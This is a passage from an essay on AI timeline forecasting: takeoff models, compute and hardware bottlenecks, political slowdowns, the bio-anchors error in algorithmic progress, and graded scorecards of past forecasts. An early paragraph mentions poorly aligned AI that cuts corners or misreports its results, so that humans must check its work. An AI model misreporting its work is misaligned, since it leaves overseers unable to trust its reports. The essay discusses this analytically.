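| 2x | 1.8x |
| 5x | 3.6x |
| 20x | 6.9x |
| 100x | 9.2x |

The fixed steps hardly matter at the pace that METR found at Anthropic, but they would matter a great deal in the months after SAR, when the fastest simulated takeoffs depend on progress continuing to accelerate. Leaving them out therefore has little effect on the forecast of whether SAR arrives in 2027, and a much larger effect on the forecast of how soon superintelligence follows. A company might reduce the delays by choosing research that needs fewer sequential steps.

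Poorly aligned AI could also slow progress. In the AIFM, an AI that is skilled enough to do a task contributes its full effort. But people have to check the work of an AI that cuts corners or misreports its results, so its uplift is smaller than its skill suggests. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align an SAR, and Halstead put a later date in his August forecast partly because imperfect alignment might limit uplift. Bodkin's model accounts for some of this checking by having researchers divide their time among implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents.

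Alignment problems can cause two kinds of delay that are easy to confuse. If untrustworthy AI does worse research, the delay is technical and belongs in the forecast. If a company chooses not to use a capable AI because it might be dangerous, the delay is deliberate, and the forecast assumes no substantial delay of this kind.

### Faster chips and factories

The AIFM takes future compute as given, so AI in the model cannot improve chip designs, speed up chip production or grow the economy that pays for the chips. Its builders agree that this makes long takeoffs too common in the simulations. In December 2025 Lifland adjusted for this by hand, raising the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The three-year figure rose more because hardware takes longer to improve than software, so hardware improvements have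 little time to matter in a one-year takeoff.

Lifland also made this adjustment because today's researchers choose projects that make sense when researchers are scarce. A company with almost unlimited AI labour could switch to projects that need more thought and fewer chips. Kwa similarly suggested that superhuman researchers might learn to get the same information from cheaper experiments. Either change would weaken the compute bottleneck without any new hardware, so it could take effect much sooner.

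How much the hardware loop adds depends on how much AI would speed up progress in chips. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks a broader question about how many years of progress, at the old pace, physical technology would make each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. Chip performance per dollar has been growing 49% a year. If chips made one and a half years of progress each year, that growth would rise to 82%, which would help only moderately. If they made five, performance per dollar would increase more than sevenfold a year.

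The answer is closely related to the dispute over TED-AI. Designing and making better chips takes skills outside AI research, as well as factories and physical tests. A forecaster who expects these requirements to slow the step from SAR to TED-AI should also make a smaller allowance for automated hardware. Someone who applies the delay but keeps the full allowance is probably assuming that AI will be much better at manufacturing than at other work outside AI research.

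### Slowdowns and politics

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A treaty like the one in *AI 2040* could delay superintelligence by a decade, far more than most changes to the model's parameters would. In the same post, the forecasters call for this sort of intervention, starting with an industry-wide pause. If governments and companies follow this advice, the forecast dates will be too early.

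Politics can also speed AI up. A government that sees itself in a race might pay for data centres or approve power plants faster. The condition excludes only slowdowns, so any such support has to enter through the input series for compute, which the modeller sets in advance.

A conditional forecast is useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, but a business or charity planning for 2029 also needs to know how likely a slowdown is. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have a much better record on technology than on politics, and that politics, economics and culture increasingly determine how AI develops. Extending a trend line works for compute, but no comparable trend exists for predicting whether two governments will sign a treaty.

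### Does slow adoption matter to a model of AI research?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how institutions could test drugs faster, instead of assuming either that superintelligence will remove the obstacle or that nobody can change it. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the underlying argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

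The strongest reply is that the AIFM does not forecast adoption. It models research inside one company, and TED-AI is defined by what an AI could do if given the resources and a few months to prepare. A forecast of TED-AI in 2027 could therefore be right even if a hospital waited until 2040 to use it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. Slow adoption is mainly an objection to the third claim.

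This reply works well for SAR over the next year or two, when companies already have most of the money and chips they need. It gets weaker for later milestones, because AI companies pay for compute with revenue and with investment that anticipates more revenue. If customers adopt AI slowly, companies may never get the compute projected in the input series. Bodkin considers a fixed compute path reasonable for about two years, barring a market crash. If Reed is right about data, slow adoption would also delay the capabilities themselves, since companies could not learn from deployments that had not happened.

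AI companies have human bottlenecks too, a point Narayanan made about a chart of how much of Anthropic's research Claude performs. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Claude led more than 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan expects AI to take over every task that people can specify clearly, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. Software engineering is the precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

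METR later found a doubled pace on well-specified tasks. This counts against the strongest version of this argument because it is an outcome for the whole company. Human bottlenecks had evidently not cancelled out the gains from AI, though they may have reduced them. Narayanan also accepts that a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could remove the human bottleneck. He thinks regulating that loop would be better than limiting compute.

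Whether companies can close the loop depends partly on how well AI does open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and its performance on tasks that are easy to verify. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with real work at OpenAI and Google and also found a growing gap.

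Patel thinks AI companies can do without much of what those reviewers look for. He argues that new concepts matter more in mathematics than long lists of solved problems, but that an AI company mainly wants training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. AI has already solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without showing much ability to ask deep questions of its own. The same persistent trial and error could find many improvements in machine learning.

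A rejected paper is therefore only indirect evidence about whether AI can improve AI. A more direct test would give AI agents and human teams the same compute and an open-ended goal, then have people judge the resulting models on real work without knowing which team produced each one. Repeating the test every few months would also measure how fast hard-to-check judgement improves, which Bodkin had to assume.

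## How accurate have such projections been?

None of the milestones in these forecasts has arrived, so nobody can yet score a predicted date for an Automated Coder (AC) or for superintelligence. People can still check whether a model's inputs were right, whether the early parts of a scenario happened on time, and how well forecasters predicted benchmark scores and revenue a year or two ahead.

### How biological anchors arrived at 2050

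In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated that the human brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed that an AI built with 2020 algorithms would need ten times as much. She then estimated the compute needed to train such an AI from its size and the number of examples it would learn from. The result was about 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by the AI's horizon, which is the number of seconds it has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A horizon of one second gives 10³⁰ FLOP, and a horizon of a million seconds (about twelve days) gives 10³⁶.

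Nobody knew the right horizon, so Cotra spread 65% of the weight over horizons from one second to 32 years. She gave another 25% to cruder anchors, such as all the computation in animal brains over evolution, and the last 10% to the chance that none of these amounts of computation would be enough.

The other inputs determined when a developer could afford that much compute. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years. Compute per dollar would double every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The earliest median she considered plausible under other assumptions was 2040.

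### The growth rate that was wrong

Scott Alexander compared these inputs with Epoch AI's later estimates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of compute, but she had assumed that algorithms would get 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 200%, a threefold improvement. She also made some smaller errors in the same direction, such as leaving out the growing length of training runs. As a result, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

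Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found a gain of about 1.7x a year. She chose a lower rate because researchers could aim directly at that benchmark, but not at a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. But the study measured progress in matching AlexNet, which was an easy task by 2019. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the simple improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

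An error in a growth rate compounds over time. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, and Alexander puts the remaining gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Training compute would close that gap in 22 years (by 2042) if it grew 3.6x a year, and in 12 years (by 2032) if it grew 10.7x a year. Cotra's date was later than 2042 because growth in spending slows in her model.

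Cotra let readers change the inputs, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. The blogger nostalgebraist had pointed out that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two guesses.

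### Was algorithmic progress the only mistake?

Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. The calculation he relies on supports this less than he suggests. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox updated Davidson's takeoff model, the successor to Cotra's. He raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5x to 12x a year, but he also cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², because he estimated that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

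| Settings in Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is an average over faster and slower scenarios. He attributes about half of the shift to the growth rates and calls the other change, which concerns how much compute advanced AI needs, more debatable. The biological anchors were supposed to provide that compute estimate.

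In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander described another weakness in the requirement, found by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had judged how much less efficient algorithms were than brains by comparing human inventions with natural equivalents, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer for the algorithms of 2000 or 2040. At Cotra's 30% a year, 20 years of algorithmic progress is a factor of 190, which is tolerable in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude. At the corrected rate of threefold a year, it is a factor of 3.5 billion, which makes the flaw much more serious.

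*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* objects to the method itself. Multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an answer that is off by less than a factor of five, because the errors partly cancel. They can't be relied on to cancel if one guess has no connection to reality. The evolution anchor, for example, is mostly an estimate of computation by nematode worms. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that dropping them barely changes the result, though he admits this may have been luck.

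The same essay argues that reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering, sped up progress in a way Cotra's model had no parameter for. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks this change is too small to explain much of a twenty-year error.

Algorithms were also not the only reason Cotra revised her own forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. Her reasons were that progress had been surprisingly fast, that a less capable AI might count as transformative, and that training with short horizons might be enough.

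The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on compute have a surprisingly good record overall. It cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who since 2001 has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 1999 that it would arrive by 2029. These dates look good because they agree with today's forecasts, which could also be wrong. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would run human-level AI by 2010, which did not happen.

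### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in April 2026.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
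| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his forecast dates 29 years earlier. In 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. Over the rest of 2025 he moved his dates four years later, after corrections to the timelines model, METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down, and early results from the AI Futures Model (AIFM).

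The finished AIFM predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, mostly because the forecasters had changed the model. Only about 0.6 years of the difference came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than they had expected.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again, this time mostly because of new data. Between December and April, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. In November the project moved its forecasts earlier again because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

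We should expect forecasters who use their evidence well to revise their forecasts in both directions. If they can predict the direction of their next revision, they should already have adjusted their forecast. Kokotajlo broke this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that he had private information and expected his next update to be towards shorter timelines, but left his median unchanged. His next update did move the median earlier.

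He also thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow in the next year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. So far they have sped up. Other forecasters also expected a slowdown. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that an earlier forecast of slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 has been revised to clearly faster progress.

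The revisions don't show that the models have become more accurate. A model can get the date right because its errors cancel. If the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027, as the project now expects, the April 2025 model, which had a bug and ignored diminishing returns, will have come closer to the right date than the better-built model that replaced it.

The revisions are also small compared with the forecasters' stated uncertainty. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for AC ran from 2027 to 2085, which is far wider than a shift of a year or two in the median. Readers who planned around the median alone would have had to change their plans several times in two years.

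### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains numbers for each period, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, could start checking it within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. It took six months instead of two, which gives a multiplier of about a third.

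In February 2026, overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, the takeoff, which takes up all of 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They first summarised each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. If all seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight must have averaged 53% to produce a mean of 75%. The graders prefer to count by category because they are more uncertain about what capabilities compute will lead to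 than about compute itself. Takeoff would start around December 2027 at a 65% pace, but around May 2027 at 84%.

Some measures were ahead of the scenario's predictions, while others were far behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

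Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph the team had shared, which contained an error.

Uplift scored lowest, at 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders said this was mostly because they had changed their estimate of how much uplift there was at the start. The low score is therefore better evidence about that first estimate than about how fast uplift was growing.

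By August, the project put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. Part of the increase came from changing the list of predictions. The graders had removed the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and about compute in late 2025. They had also split uplift into public and internal figures. So we can't use the two grades to measure how much progress accelerated in between.

The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. In it, China brings its AI companies and computing power together under central control by mid-2026. That had not happened, and Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The leading American companies were also closer together than predicted, with a lead of zero to two months at the end of 2025 instead of three to nine.

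The largest error concerned public salience, or how much attention ordinary people pay to AI. The survey the team chose as its measure showed no increase. The forecasters suspected that they had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the survey deserves more trust than their impression. Another suggestion was to leave out salience when calculating the pace, since AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it.

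Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 proved accurate, including that of AI agents as impressive but unreliable. Some were easy to get right, and Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that their account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. Other claims are hard to grade, such as those about whether a model's good behaviour reflects a real commitment to honesty.

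### Forecasts made by judgement

Todd scored forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026, including his own. Many came from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who all answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
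| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems. Todd did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He predicted faster progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, but actual progress was much faster still. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

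Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. He also treated a rise in benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,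 predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Other groups did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI compared results at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts from a survey about that year. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60%, compared with 72.6%), and the hacking benchmark Cybench (62%, compared with 82%), but too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, compared with 81%). They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

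Some individuals expected far too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, would be 75% by the end of 2025, but it was 37.2%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI researchers six years later and judged their answers on 32 milestones to be about right overall. Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress therefore describes a period in which progress sped up, and may not hold for the next one.

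### Technology and politics

Nardo's view that forecasters do better on technology than on politics rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 as a year-by-year story of the next five years. It correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves while reasoning and then become agents. Its estimate of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run of 2024 was also roughly right. But it predicted a flood of AI propaganda, AI that changes people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological networks. The internet did not divide in this way, and Kokotajlo says that there was less propaganda than he feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion.

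The story's accurate technical predictions are not evidence that detailed models forecast well, because Kokotajlo wrote it almost entirely by intuition. The project's best guess is still that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind, an outcome that depended on the choices of companies and governments as well as on technology.

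The pattern has exceptions. The researchers who were 28 years off about mathematics were making a technical forecast in their own field, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. So accuracy seems to depend more on whether forecasters extend technical trends and take the results seriously than on whether the question is technical. According to Nardo, the growing importance of political questions also explains why recent forecasts are less precise. *What 2026 Looks Like* described one future, while the project's later forecasts give a wide range of dates and treat political decisions as external conditions.

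### Why the record is a weak test

Ten or twenty graded forecasts contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. A better model usually raises scores in mathematics, coding and computer use together, and revenue follows. Anyone who doubted the faster trend after 2024 was therefore likely to forecast too low on nearly every question. If the errors of ten forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the ten together provide about as much information about a forecaster's general bias as 1.2 independent forecasts.

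Most of the graded forecasts also looked less than two years ahead, and some important errors are still small after that time. Growth of 3.6x a year and growth of 10.7x a year give results that differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of more than 50,000 after ten. A forecaster could predict next year's benchmark results well and still be wrong about AGI by decades, or predict them badly and be right about AGI by luck.

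Forecasters often graded their own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their predictions and calculations in a spreadsheet, so others can check the arithmetic. But they had to choose which predictions to count and how to combine them, and the result ranged from 58% to 84% depending on those choices.

Modellers can get more tests without waiting by backtesting, which means fitting a model to data up to some past date, running it forward and comparing the output with what happened next. A plain trend can be tested this way. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. Doubling it every seven months, the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, gives about two hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval was above five. The trend was therefore much too slow over those three years.

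The same test provides almost no evidence about the feedback loop, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. In Kwa's model, with mid-range settings, automating 5% of research tasks raises research output by 1%, and automating 20% raises it by less than 5%. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 2x to 50x, so nobody could detect an effect that small in the historical data. Models with a strong loop or no loop would fit the years before 2025 equally well, but their forecasts for 2030 could differ enormously.

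Modellers also know how the past turned out and can adjust the equations until the model reproduces it. Only predictions made in advance avoid this problem. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 was the first such test of the loop, and the AIFM had given the result a very low probability.
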